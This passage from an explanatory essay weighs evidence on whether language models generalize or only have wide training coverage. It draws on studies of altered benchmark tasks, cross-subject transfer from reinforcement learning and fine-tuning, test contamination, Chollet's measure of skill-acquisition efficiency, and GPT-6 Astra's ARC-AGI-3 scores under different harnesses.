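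A model might fail because it ignored the new rule. To check this, Wu and colleagues added a much easier question that depended on the rule, such as which number comes next in base 9 or where the knights start. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The models did better than chance on most altered tasks, which suggests some general method, but consistently and substantially worse than on the usual versions. They concluded that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under the usual rules.

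People would also be slower and less accurate in base 9, so a drop by itself doesn't show that a model lacks the general method. The size of the drop matters, as does whether the altered task is equally hard. *MemoReason* (2026) criticises earlier tests with invented facts because the real and invented versions often had different questions or passages that arranged the evidence differently. It keeps the task fixed and changes only how familiar the people and things in it are, which leaves fewer possible explanations for a difference in scores.

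Another approach keeps the rules and changes only the surface. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), which became a standard reference for sceptics, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 problems from GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school mathematics problems, and turned each into a template with blanks for names and numbers. Filling each template 50 times gave 5,000 new problems. All 25 models they tested did worse on the new problems, which they took as evidence of limits in the models' logical reasoning. In a separate test, adding a single clause to a problem lowered accuracy by up to 65%.

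The first of these results looks weaker after a re-analysis. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the same models. With only 100 original problems, a model whose true accuracy is 80% will often score about four points too high or too low by chance. Using a statistical method that accounts for differences in problem difficulty, Długosz and colleagues found a significant change in only 8 of the 20 models. In five of those eight, the effect was no longer significant once they changed the format of the worked examples in the prompt.

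Długosz and colleagues noticed that the new problems contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had claimed otherwise. A model that sets up a problem correctly and then makes a mistake in a long multiplication is not reproducing a memorised answer. When Długosz and colleagues accounted for the larger numbers, the drop in accuracy was no longer statistically significant in half of the remaining cases. The models without a significant drop may still have been affected by the changes, since a real drop can be too small to detect. Długosz and colleagues also left out OpenAI's models and did not repeat Mirzadeh and colleagues' test with added clauses.

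Distracting text seems to have become less of a problem for newer models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same 100 problems and adds irrelevant context, among other changes. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed, but o4-mini's and Gemini 2.5 Flash's did not. On harder problems, rewording still causes failures in some newer models. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists an olympiad-style problem on which GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 60% after a rewording that kept the meaning the same. On another, typing errors reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy from 60% to 30%. The organisers selected these problems to show that failures can occur, so the figures are not averages, but they do show that a model can solve a problem every time in one wording and be unreliable in another.

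Models can also ignore a changed rule that is stated in the problem. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite standard problems around an invented rule. Models trained with reinforcement learning tended to ignore the invented rule and use the familiar one, as the router's specialists would.

The largest drop comes from unfamiliar programming languages. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tests models on 80 problems, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, in five languages invented largely as jokes or puzzles. One of these, Brainfuck, has only eight commands, which move along a row of memory cells and change the numbers in them. In principle, all five languages can perform any computation that Python can. The best models solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the best result in these five languages was 11.2%, even with full documentation in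 the prompt and up to five chances to revise a failed program. Adding three worked examples to the prompt, without revisions, raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

Sharma and Chopra attribute most of this gap to a lack of training data. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, about 685,000 public repositories are tagged Python, compared with 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs look like plays. But scarcity can't be the whole explanation, because the best model solved more problems in Befunge-98, which has only 86 repositories, than in Brainfuck. These languages are also hard by design, and a person who writes fluent Python would struggle with them too. The test included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and later models may do better. Still, the result shows that these models' perfect scores in Python didn't come from a programming ability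 they could apply to any language after reading its manual.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

Transfer experiments test the last row of the table of predictions. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems and nothing else. One copy was trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to reproduce solutions that a larger model had written. The other was trained by reinforcement learning, in which it wrote its own solutions and got a reward when the final answer was right.

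| Test | Before | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| Science questions (GPQA) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |

Both copies became much better at mathematics. Reinforcement learning also improved the other results, while supervised fine-tuning made several of them worse. Huan and colleagues found a similar contrast in an audit of over 20 published models. One likely reason is that reinforcement learning trains a model on text it already tends to produce, whereas supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate another model's text, including patterns that have nothing to do with mathematics.

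The study's summary measure probably overstates the transfer. It divides the average relative gain on other tests by the relative gain in mathematics, and comes to about 80% for other reasoning tasks after reinforcement learning. Most of this comes from one planning test, ACPBench, where the score rose about sixfold, from 10.7% to 65.4%. In a later study, the same model scored 54.3% on that test before reinforcement learning. Using that starting score, the measure would be about 14%.

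That later study, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT on mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' project.

| Test | Qwen, before and after | Gemma, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3% → 33.1% | 25.9% → 28.4% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4% → 35.3% | 30.5% → 30.8% |
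| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3% → 66.1% | 69.3% → 65.0% |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0% → 63.5% | 76.5% → 68.1% |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9% → 22.7% | 43.3% → 52.6% |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2% → 59.6% | 69.3% → 68.1% |

Training on the same mathematics made Qwen better at planning and worse at using tools, and had the opposite effects on Gemma. Qwen also became worse at following instructions, which had not happened in Huan and colleagues' experiment. So the effect of mathematics training on other subjects depends on the model and the details of training, and success in mathematics is a poor predictor of that effect.

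Supervised fine-tuning again did more damage than reinforcement learning, although it gave Qwen a much higher score on AIME 2024 (63.0%). Some of the damage may reflect a limit on answer length rather than lost knowledge. After supervised fine-tuning, Qwen scored zero on one science test, but its score on the GPQA science questions rose from 42.4% to 56.1%. The first test cut off answers after 4,096 tokens, so a model that had learned to write long solutions may not have finished them.

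Cheng and colleagues explain the mixed results by separating the choice of a strategy from carrying it out:

chance of success = sum over strategies of (chance of choosing the strategy × chance that it works)

Suppose a model can either work step by step or answer directly. On one kind of logic problem, working step by step succeeds 80% of the time and answering directly 10%. If the model works step by step only 20% of the time, its chance of success is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. Training in mathematics then leads it to work step by step 70% of the time on all kinds of task, which raises its success on the logic problem to 59%. On another task, where answering directly succeeds 80% of the time and working step by step 10%, the same change lowers success from 66% to 31%. In both cases, the model carries out each strategy as well as it did before.

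Evidence from the models' solutions partly supports this. Across 240 questions, with 16 attempts at each, the average number of different methods Qwen used per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after reinforcement learning. But 12.7% of its solutions after training used a method that had not appeared in the original model's 16 attempts at that question. These methods may have been new, or the original model may have used them too rarely to appear in 16 attempts. A language model did most of the sorting into methods, so these figures are somewhat uncertain.

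On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen solved 33% of problems on a single attempt, about twice as many as the original. With 1,024 attempts, however, the original solved 90% and the trained model 83%. Training had made good solutions more likely without widening the range of problems the model could solve given many attempts. On BoxNet, a task where the original seldom succeeded, the trained model did better on both measures, solving 51% with 1,024 attempts compared with the original's 34%. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen that range, at least within a fixed number of attempts, but often it only makes the model more likely to use abilities it already gained in pre-training.

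Learning how to present an answer can also look like transfer. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained a small model to find counterexamples to false theorems. Its score on MATH-500, a general mathematics test, rose from 13% to 55% after supervised fine-tuning and to 65% after reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the original score was low largely because the model hadn't written its answers in the required form. The ten-point gain from reinforcement learning is therefore better evidence of transfer than the 42-point gain from fine-tuning. The same doubt applies to CoQA, where a base model with no further training scores only 10 to 12% on questions about a passage it is given.

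Some subjects seem to improve with almost any training, while others improve mainly when the model trains on them directly. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), reinforcement learning on ordinary chat requests improved mathematics and code nearly as much as training on mathematics did, but open-ended writing improved only with a reward model, a second model that scores the quality of answers. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that training the model Qwen3-4B-Base on other subjects improved its mathematics, but that logic and puzzles responded mainly to their own exercises. In *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025), the largest models, with 14 billion weights, even got worse at a logic puzzle as they trained on mathematics. Mathematics may improve so easily because these models had already learned much of the skill in pre-training. All of these models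 are small by 2026 standards, though, and the leading ones might behave differently.

The best recent evidence on a large model comes from programming. Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, trained Kimi K2.7 Code, which has a trillion weights, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model improved on all six outside benchmarks. Four of these used a harness not used in training, or set harder tasks with open internet access. Its score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 67.4% to 82.0%. On SWE-Marathon, where a model has to build a complete system over several hours, it completed 5 of 20 projects, up from 1.

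Mehta and colleagues compared failed and successful attempts. On one benchmark, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the requested change. The trained model was better at implementing every requirement, checking its own work and not breaking what already worked. The researchers argue that it had learned a way of finishing work rather than new facts about programming. Such a habit could help in many jobs, but the training and all six benchmarks were in programming, and the three researchers work at Surge AI, the company whose tasks they were testing. They also cite earlier work by their group in which training on office tasks, without any software engineering, raised the score on SWE-Bench Pro, one of the six benchmarks, from 20.5% to 26.3%. This gain of 5.8 points came from training less similar to the benchmark, yet it was larger than the 4.7 points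 Kimi gained there from training on programming. The comparison is loose, because Kimi started from a much higher score, 60.1%.

In these results, training a model in one subject changes its performance in others, for better and for worse, so its skills are not independent. But the gains are too uneven to come from a single ability that any training improves.

### What the models have in common inside

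Interpretability researchers look for shared skills directly, by studying the numbers a model computes between input and output. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The model used largely the same internal features (patterns of activity that correspond to a concept) to represent smallness and oppositeness in all three languages, and other features then selected a word in the right language. They also found that features involved in addition were active in texts with no explicit sum, such as a citation where the model had to work out a year.

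This is strong evidence that the model doesn't have a separate specialist for each language, and some evidence that it doesn't have one for each subject. It doesn't show how far the sharing extends. Smallness is the same concept in every language, but it is much less clear what law and chess would share. Training also covered all three languages very well, so the finding provides no evidence about languages or tasks outside that coverage. The method also captures only part of a model's computation, and researchers choose the examples.

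Huan and colleagues used a cruder method to study why supervised fine-tuning harmed performance in other subjects. They reduced a model's internal activity to two dimensions and measured how far it moved during training. On mathematics questions, it moved 8.5 units after reinforcement learning and about 20 after supervised fine-tuning. They conclude that reinforcement learning keeps the model's internal structure more stable, and that this protects its other skills.

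Their results for everyday tasks such as CoQA and IFEval do not fit this explanation well, because the distance activity moved was evidently a poor predictor, on its own, of which skills survived. Activity moved almost as far after reinforcement learning (36.9 units) as after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions (38.2 units). Yet the average score on these tasks rose from 45.7% to 53.2% with reinforcement learning and fell to 21.1% with fine-tuning. In a second supervised model, trained on shorter solutions, activity moved three times as far and the average score was 29.0%.

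### Why "unseen" is hard to establish

These results would be easier to interpret if evaluators knew what the models had seen in training. If the training data includes test questions, a problem called contamination, a model may score well by remembering the answers. Sharma and Chopra describe an attempt to measure this in which researchers wrote new problems in the style of GSM8K. Some models did up to 8% worse on these than on the published problems.

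Searching the training data for exact copies would miss generated exercises that share a test's pattern without copying any of it, and outsiders rarely have the data to search. Sharma and Chopra use repository counts as a substitute and also argue that nobody would pay to train a model in a language without commercial use. This is plausible, but a well-known benchmark can itself give developers a reason to train on its subject. Wu and colleagues claimed only that the usual versions of their tasks were far more common than the altered ones, not that the altered ones were new to the models, since textbooks explain base 9.

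Transfer experiments avoid part of the problem because they compare the same model before and after training, so anything it had memorised from pre-training helps it both times. But they can't show that a model has gone beyond its training coverage. Qwen's pre-training included a great deal of code, so when practice in mathematics improves its programming, the pre-training data may already have covered both skills well. The experiment shows that the skills are connected, but only a really new task can show whether the connection extends beyond that coverage.

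Tasks created after a model's training ended are the safest test of generalization. Mehta and colleagues collected their training tasks before four of their six benchmarks came out, and checked for overlap with all six. This guards against the model reproducing answers it saw in that stage of training, but the kind of work isn't new, since programmers have been fixing bugs and adding features for decades.

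### How far coverage can go

If generalization is limited, developers can still compensate by training models on a wider range of things. Epoch AI quotes the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who asks how far one can get by "putting an insane number of things in distribution", meaning in the training data. Epoch doubts that this approach has any limit in principle.

Developers take this route seriously enough to buy specialized training environments. They might buy them even if other exercises helped a little, since a model should learn to prepare tax returns faster by practising tax returns. It would be more informative to know how much each purchase improves a model, and on which tasks. In the study by Mehta and colleagues, training on 1,700 tasks raised scores on hundreds of others, so developers at least don't have to buy every programming task. If the same number of tasks also raised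 scores in law and accounting, developers would have much less reason to buy environments for each industry.

Wide coverage may be all that users need. In remarks quoted in *Podcast Jeremy Howard is bearish on LLMs*, the machine-learning researcher Jeremy Howard says that language models cannot go outside their training distribution, but adds that the distribution is enormous and its contents can be combined in very many ways. Most requests resemble something people have already written about. Systems A and B are equally good for someone who only asks for covered tasks.

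It seems unfair to count separate training against a model, since humans also train for each profession and nobody calls a lawyer narrow because she can't perform surgery. Ng answers that people need far less training. A typical person has read vastly less text than a model and has practised far less on computers, yet can handle a wider range of tasks. The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, since it ignores what evolution built into the brain, but it identifies the right difference. A lawyer differs from a narrow program because she could have become a surgeon, and could still learn most of a new job from a few explanations and some practice.

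Wide coverage and generalization stop being equivalent when tasks change. Suppose new software, laws and products replace a fifth of all tasks, and both systems were trained on all of the old tasks that were replaced but none of the new ones. System A's coverage falls from 95% to 75%, and its expected score from 86% to 70%. System B's coverage falls from 60% to 40%, but its expected score falls only to 84%. System A can recover, but only after its developer notices the new tasks, builds exercises for them and trains it again.

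The other difference is the cost of adding each task. If an engineer needs a week to build exercises for one task, a thousand tasks would take about 20 years of work, which a large developer can easily afford. A million tasks would take about 20,000 years. Many of those tasks would be rare, such as following the internal procedures of one small firm, and no developer would earn back the cost of covering them.

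Combinations of skills make this much worse, since a thousand skills form about 500,000 pairs and 166 million groups of three. A model that can combine skills it learned separately needs no extra training for these, but if every combination required its own exercises, no training set could cover them all. Models do handle many combinations that nobody could have prepared one by one, such as explaining a tax rule as a sonnet in French, so they clearly don't need separate exercises for every combination.

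An evaluator can test whether a system generalizes or only has wide coverage by measuring how its performance changes as tasks move away from its training. The evaluator can change the rules of familiar tasks while keeping the difficulty the same, use tasks that arose after training ended, and check whether practice in one subject improves others, apart from gains due to learning the answer format. A system is general in this sense if its scores fall only slightly under these changes and if new tasks take less work to add as it learns more. A narrow system with wide coverage does well on tasks within that coverage, but on other tasks it applies familiar rules or fails, and each new task takes its developer as much work as the one before. The models tested so far fall between the two. They do transfer what they learn, but unevenly, and their scores drop sharply on some unfamiliar tasks.

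## Generality as the ability to learn unfamiliar tasks

A list of a lawyer's skills would not show whether she could have become a surgeon. Some researchers therefore judge a system's generality by how it acquires skills rather than by how many it already has. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, François Chollet (2019) turned this idea into a formal definition and a test.

### How developers can buy skill

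Chollet starts from an inference people make about each other. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it, and the abilities they used to learn it would also have let them learn many other things. The inference fails for a program, because its developers can give it the skill by other means.

One way to make a program skilful at a task is to build in prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did. The intelligence was the engineers', and the program only recorded its results. Another way is to add data. Chollet describes a program that stores game situations with a good response to each, and in a new situation uses the response stored for the most similar one. It is a slightly more flexible version of Block's table of replies. It works only in situations close to the stored ones. If developers can generate unlimited examples, as they can for a video game,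 they can make it as skilful as they like, but it never gets any better at learning other tasks.

His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of practice. It played a restricted version with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who weren't champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

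Chollet concludes that skill at a task the developers knew about in advance is poor evidence of intelligence. He proposes to measure skill-acquisition efficiency instead, which is how little experience a system needs to become competent at a new task, given what it already knows. In simplified form,

result for one task = skill × generalization difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The system's intelligence is the average of these results over a chosen range of tasks, with a weight for how much the evaluator values each one. Chollet defines the terms by reference to the shortest program that does the task to the required standard, which he calls the solution:

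- Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the system already contains when it starts.
- Experience is the amount of relevant and new information the system receives in training, relative to the length of the solution. Repetition doesn't count for a system that absorbed the information the first time, but it does for one that didn't.
- Generalization difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its prior knowledge or from the simplest program that fits its training examples. If this is zero, the task involves no adaptation and the system earns nothing for it.

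Suppose three systems learn to recognise a newly discovered plant disease in photographs, and all eventually score 90%. The figures below are invented, and skill counts as 1 for every system that reaches 90%.

| System | Examples needed | Prior knowledge | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 10 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Slow learner | 10 million | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
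| Prepared system | 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The fast and slow learners start with the same knowledge, but the slow one needs to see the same information repeatedly. They would score equally on a test of skill, but the fast learner scores ten times higher on Chollet's measure. Like the fast learner, the prepared system needs only ten examples, but its developer had already trained it on a very similar disease. Needing few examples is therefore good evidence of efficient learning only if the systems being compared started with similarly little knowledge.

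Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real model because they depend on Kolmogorov complexity, which is not computable. Chollet offers the definition as a guide for research and says that other definitions may be equally valid. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary written as a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that everything people mean by the word reduces to learning efficiency.

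Chollet always measures intelligence over a particular range of tasks, so a high result shows generality only if that range is wide. A system that learns board games in minutes might never learn a language. This qualifies the claim in *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022) that a more intelligent system in Chollet's sense is automatically more general because it can acquire a broader range of skills.

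### From coloured grids to games without instructions

Chollet dealt with the problem of prior knowledge in practice by using tasks that require almost none beyond what all people share. His Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, relies on a few basic ideas, such as that objects persist, some objects pursue goals, and shapes can be symmetrical or lie inside one another. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, describes how the design has changed over three versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) adds human results for the first two.

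| | ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | ARC-AGI-3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the solver sees | A few pairs of coloured grids, each showing a "before" and an "after", and a new "before" grid | The same format, with several rules that interact | A grid of 64 by 64 cells that changes after each action |
| What the solver has to do | Work out the rule and produce the missing grid | The same | Discover the controls, the rules and the goal, then reach it |
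| Time people take | About 30 seconds per task | About 5 minutes per task | About 7 minutes per attempt at a game (median) |
| Human results | Two people scored 97% and 98%, and together solved everything | At least two people solved each task | At least two of ten people completed each game |

AI systems made little progress on ARC-AGI-1 for years, scoring below 20% until 2024, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The winner of a 2020 competition reached about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 the best competition score rose to 55.5%. The breakthrough that year was test-time training, in which a model keeps learning from the examples in the task it is trying to solve. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3 were then the first commercial systems to make real progress. Training on more text had not been enough,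 and as of March 2026 models without a reasoning stage still did poorly.

AI systems made faster progress on ARC-AGI-2. By the end of 2025, ARC Prize had recorded scores of 24% for the best competition entry, which cost 20 cents per task to run, and 37.6% for Claude Opus 4.5, which cost $2.20 per task. A system that repeatedly revised Gemini 3 Pro's answers scored 54%.

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the puzzles with short games. At each turn, the player can press one of up to five keys, undo the last move or select a cell. The player is not told what these actions do or how to win. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private.

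The score depends on how many actions a system needs:

score for a level = (human actions / the system's actions)²

The human figure is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level, or the higher of the two middle values if an even number completed it. A system that takes twice as many actions scores 25% on the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and credit for beating the human figure is capped. A score of 60% therefore doesn't mean that a system completed 60% of the games.

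ARC Prize states that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it. This does not imply that a typical person would complete every game. OpenAI estimates from the published logs that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, which are easier than the private ones.

### Which system each of Astra's scores describes

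When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Claude Opus 4.6. In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

The standard harness gives every developer's model the same plain interface. The model can carry forward notes it chooses to write, but it loses the private reasoning behind its earlier moves. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, uses features OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning available from one move to the next, and when the record grows too long, it condenses the record instead of dropping the oldest part, a step ARC Prize calls compaction.

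OpenAI had argued for such settings in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had to work out each game from scratch after every action, and that the standard harness discarded the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. With both settings changed, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

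Astra's results at different levels of reasoning effort show how much these features matter:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra did better in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the standard harness with reasoning effort set to maximum. For this model, keeping track of what it had already worked out helped more than thinking longer about each move.

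Astra scored 62.7% with only its own notes to rely on and 99.9% with OpenAI's memory software. The first figure is the right one for comparing models. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the standard harness, and Claude Opus 5 had an official score of 30.16%. News reports, including TNW's, compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, but that gap reflects both a better model and a different harness.

The higher figure seems fairer for judging whether a system can learn an unfamiliar game. Human players remember their earlier thinking, and none of the human testers had to start again from written notes after every move. The adapter also contains no advice about the games. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness to treat all developers alike, and because it expects a future AGI to cope with these conditions. It now reports both scores.

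In the adapter, at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had predicted that people would remain more efficient than AI systems even once the systems could finish the games. In a statement on OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

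However, the comparison counts only actions in the game, so reasoning longer between moves does not lower a model's score. The maximum-effort run in the adapter cost $17,332 for 55 games, or about $315 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses. Astra needed less experience than people did but cost far more per game. Chollet had noted in 2019 that efficiency could also be measured in computation, time or energy.

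ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a near-perfect score would not prove that a system had reached AGI, and it later repeated this about Astra. The benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true of few jobs. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), written after executives had declared that AGI was here, adds that no test of AGI is generally accepted.

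### Training for the test

A more serious doubt is whether the games were unfamiliar. Developers can prepare for the private tasks without seeing them. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method for doing this with the older versions of the test. A developer has a model invent new puzzles in the same style, solve them and check the solutions, then trains the model on the successful reasoning and repeats. This can produce millions of exercises, enough that little in the real test is new.

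ARC Prize believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. In one test, Gemini 3 Deep Think received grids of numbers with no mention of ARC or of colours. In its reasoning, it still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers. This is strong evidence that the model had seen ARC material in training, but not that its score depended on this material.

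In Chollet's terms, such practice prepares a system for the test instead of making it a faster learner. It raises the score, which is all the test reports, but it also increases the system's prior knowledge and lowers the generalization difficulty, so intelligence by his measure may not have risen at all.

As a precaution, ARC Prize gave the private games in the third version a broader set of rules than the 25 public ones and made sure the two sets had little in common. The designers also compared games in pairs, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and be less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

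The public games show why this was necessary. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a score of 95.3% on these games for a harness into which the foundation deliberately built as much human knowledge as it could. In an earlier experiment, researchers at Duke University designed a harness around three of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one variant of a game they hadn't seen, but the model stayed at 0% on another. After Astra's release, the software project Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claimed a near-perfect score for Claude Opus 5 in its own harness. That is far above the model's official result, but it is a vendor's claim.

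These precautions make it unlikely that Astra had memorised solutions. OpenAI could still have trained it on thousands of invented grid games with similar controls, and outsiders can't check. Even so, a model that learned from such practice how to explore, form a hypothesis and test it would have learned something useful. ARC-AGI-3 can't show whether such a model could do the same with unfamiliar office software or laboratory instruments.

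Dhar and colleagues make a different objection, that ARC scores are a poor guide to what people want from a model. They point to a mismatch between ARC scores and users' votes on LMArena, and their charts show that models with strong ARC results don't reliably do well on practical tasks such as answering questions and extracting names from text.

This is a good reason not to choose a chatbot by its ARC score, but a weaker reason to think that ARC fails to measure learning. Most requests to a chatbot resemble ones its training covered, and users may also reward a pleasant style, so a model that learns well and one with broad training could easily rank in a different order on the two tests. But if skill at ARC never helped with anything else, it would be one more narrow skill. ARC Prize responds that ARC-AGI-1 identified the first reasoning models when no other benchmark did, and that capable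 coding tools followed. This is some evidence that skill at ARC is connected to practical work, though it is a single episode reported by the test's own designers.

### Learning that lasts

Astra's weights don't change while it plays a game, so what it learns about the rules exists only in its notes and in the reasoning that the harness preserves. This learning within a session can be impressive. Astra invented a compact notation for recording where objects were, which controls moved them and what it planned to do next. In a third harness, where it could run code, it wrote a program to find its way through a maze, then others to deal with guards and predict the movements of patrols.

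If a model's learning lasted, it would play its hundredth game better because of the first ninety-nine, or still know how to play a game after a month away. ARC-AGI-3 doesn't measure either, since it scores each game separately, on the system's first encounter with it. Chollet made the same simplification in 2019 by assuming that a system starts every new task with only its built-in knowledge, though he noted that the definition could be extended to learning over a lifetime. A system could therefore get full marks on ARC-AGI-3 and still score zero for long-term memory storage, which was GPT-5's score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale.

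People don't have this division. Someone who learns a new filing system on Monday still knows it on Tuesday without retraining. A developer can get a similar effect by fine-tuning the model on what happened in the session, but then the developer decides what is worth keeping.

The other approach is to keep the notes. *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents learned from one another's experience. An agent using GPT-5.6 won all 183 levels of the 25 public games and left manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then scored 96.42% using those manuals. What the first model learned was therefore still useful after its session ended, and to a model from another company.

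This is the most direct evidence of lasting learning from the ARC tests in 2026, but it comes from the company that makes the software and covers only the public games. More importantly, Gemini already had instructions for the games it played, so its score is weak evidence of whether experience with some games helps with new ones.

Whether stored notes count as learning depends on whether the files are counted as part of the system, as with GPT-5's zero for memory. The notes may be enough for a user if the system can find the right one among thousands and apply it to a case that doesn't exactly match. Bedi's experiment tests neither ability. So a model that plays new games more efficiently than people do has not filled the gap in continual learning that Hassabis named in January 2026.

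### Definitions built on adaptation

Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing the term AGI with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence. A system has this intelligence if it can learn to surpass humans at anything important that humans do, and can also learn useful tasks that are beyond humans. They prefer definitions that require a system to learn tasks over those that require it to do them, because learning has an obvious measure, the speed of adaptation to a new task. Definitions based on doing tasks require an ever-growing list of tests.

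They place Chollet's definition on the right side of this division but still reject it, because he describes human intelligence as general only "in a limited sense", which they regard as a contradiction in terms. The dispute is mostly about the word "general", since both sides agree that people learn quickly within a limited range and want to measure learning.

The more important difference is that speed alone leaves out prior knowledge. Measured by speed, the prepared system in the earlier example looks as good as the fast learner, because both need ten examples. Goldfeder and colleagues also need someone to choose which new tasks to test, and their standard is very high. A machine that could learn every human job as quickly as a person and do it equally well would not qualify, because it would not surpass anyone.

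In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, an independently published book, Kriuk (2026) defines a system as adaptive to the extent that it performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks without needing humans to choose its hyperparameters. These are settings that the system doesn't learn from data, such as the type of network, its size, and how strongly each batch of examples changes the weights. Kriuk estimates that a typical project has more than fifty, sometimes several hundred. In this account, narrow systems need humans to choose many settings, more adaptive systems need fewer, and general systems would also form their own goals.

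Kriuk argues that making models larger has produced only "broader narrow intelligence". Large models cover an enormous range of tasks, but they still depend on people, who now choose the prompts, the fine-tuning data and the documents to retrieve. A large language model also keeps the same structure for every problem, even where a simple decision tree would work better.

The idea fits the ARC results in one respect. Astra's score rose by 37 points because people chose a different way of managing its memory, and the Duke harness raised another model's score on one game from zero to almost full marks. Such help can make a system look more adaptable than it is, so evaluators should record it.

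A count of settings is a crude measure, however. The choice of training data may matter more than fifty minor settings combined. The timing of the tuning also matters. Developers set most of a language model's hyperparameters once, and millions of users then give it different tasks without changing them, whereas an older system usually needed a new round of choices for each new task. Human work per additional task would be a better measure, and by that measure language models are much less narrow than Kriuk suggests. The point about fixed structure is also weaker for a model that can write programs. Astra wrote a maze-solving program when a task required one, although the structure of its network stayed the same.

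By the standard of learning, a system is general if it becomes competent at many unrelated kinds of unfamiliar task with about as little experience as a person needs, without specialists adapting it to each one. It must also retain what it learns and use it to learn later tasks faster. A narrow system with wide reach may score equally well, but its developers first have to supply data, exercises or a specially designed harness for each new kind of task. With OpenAI's memory software, Astra learns one family of grid games with about as little experience as a person needs. Its ARC-AGI-3 scores provide no evidence that it can do the same for other kinds of task, or that it retains what it learns.

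## The definition of generality by economically valuable work

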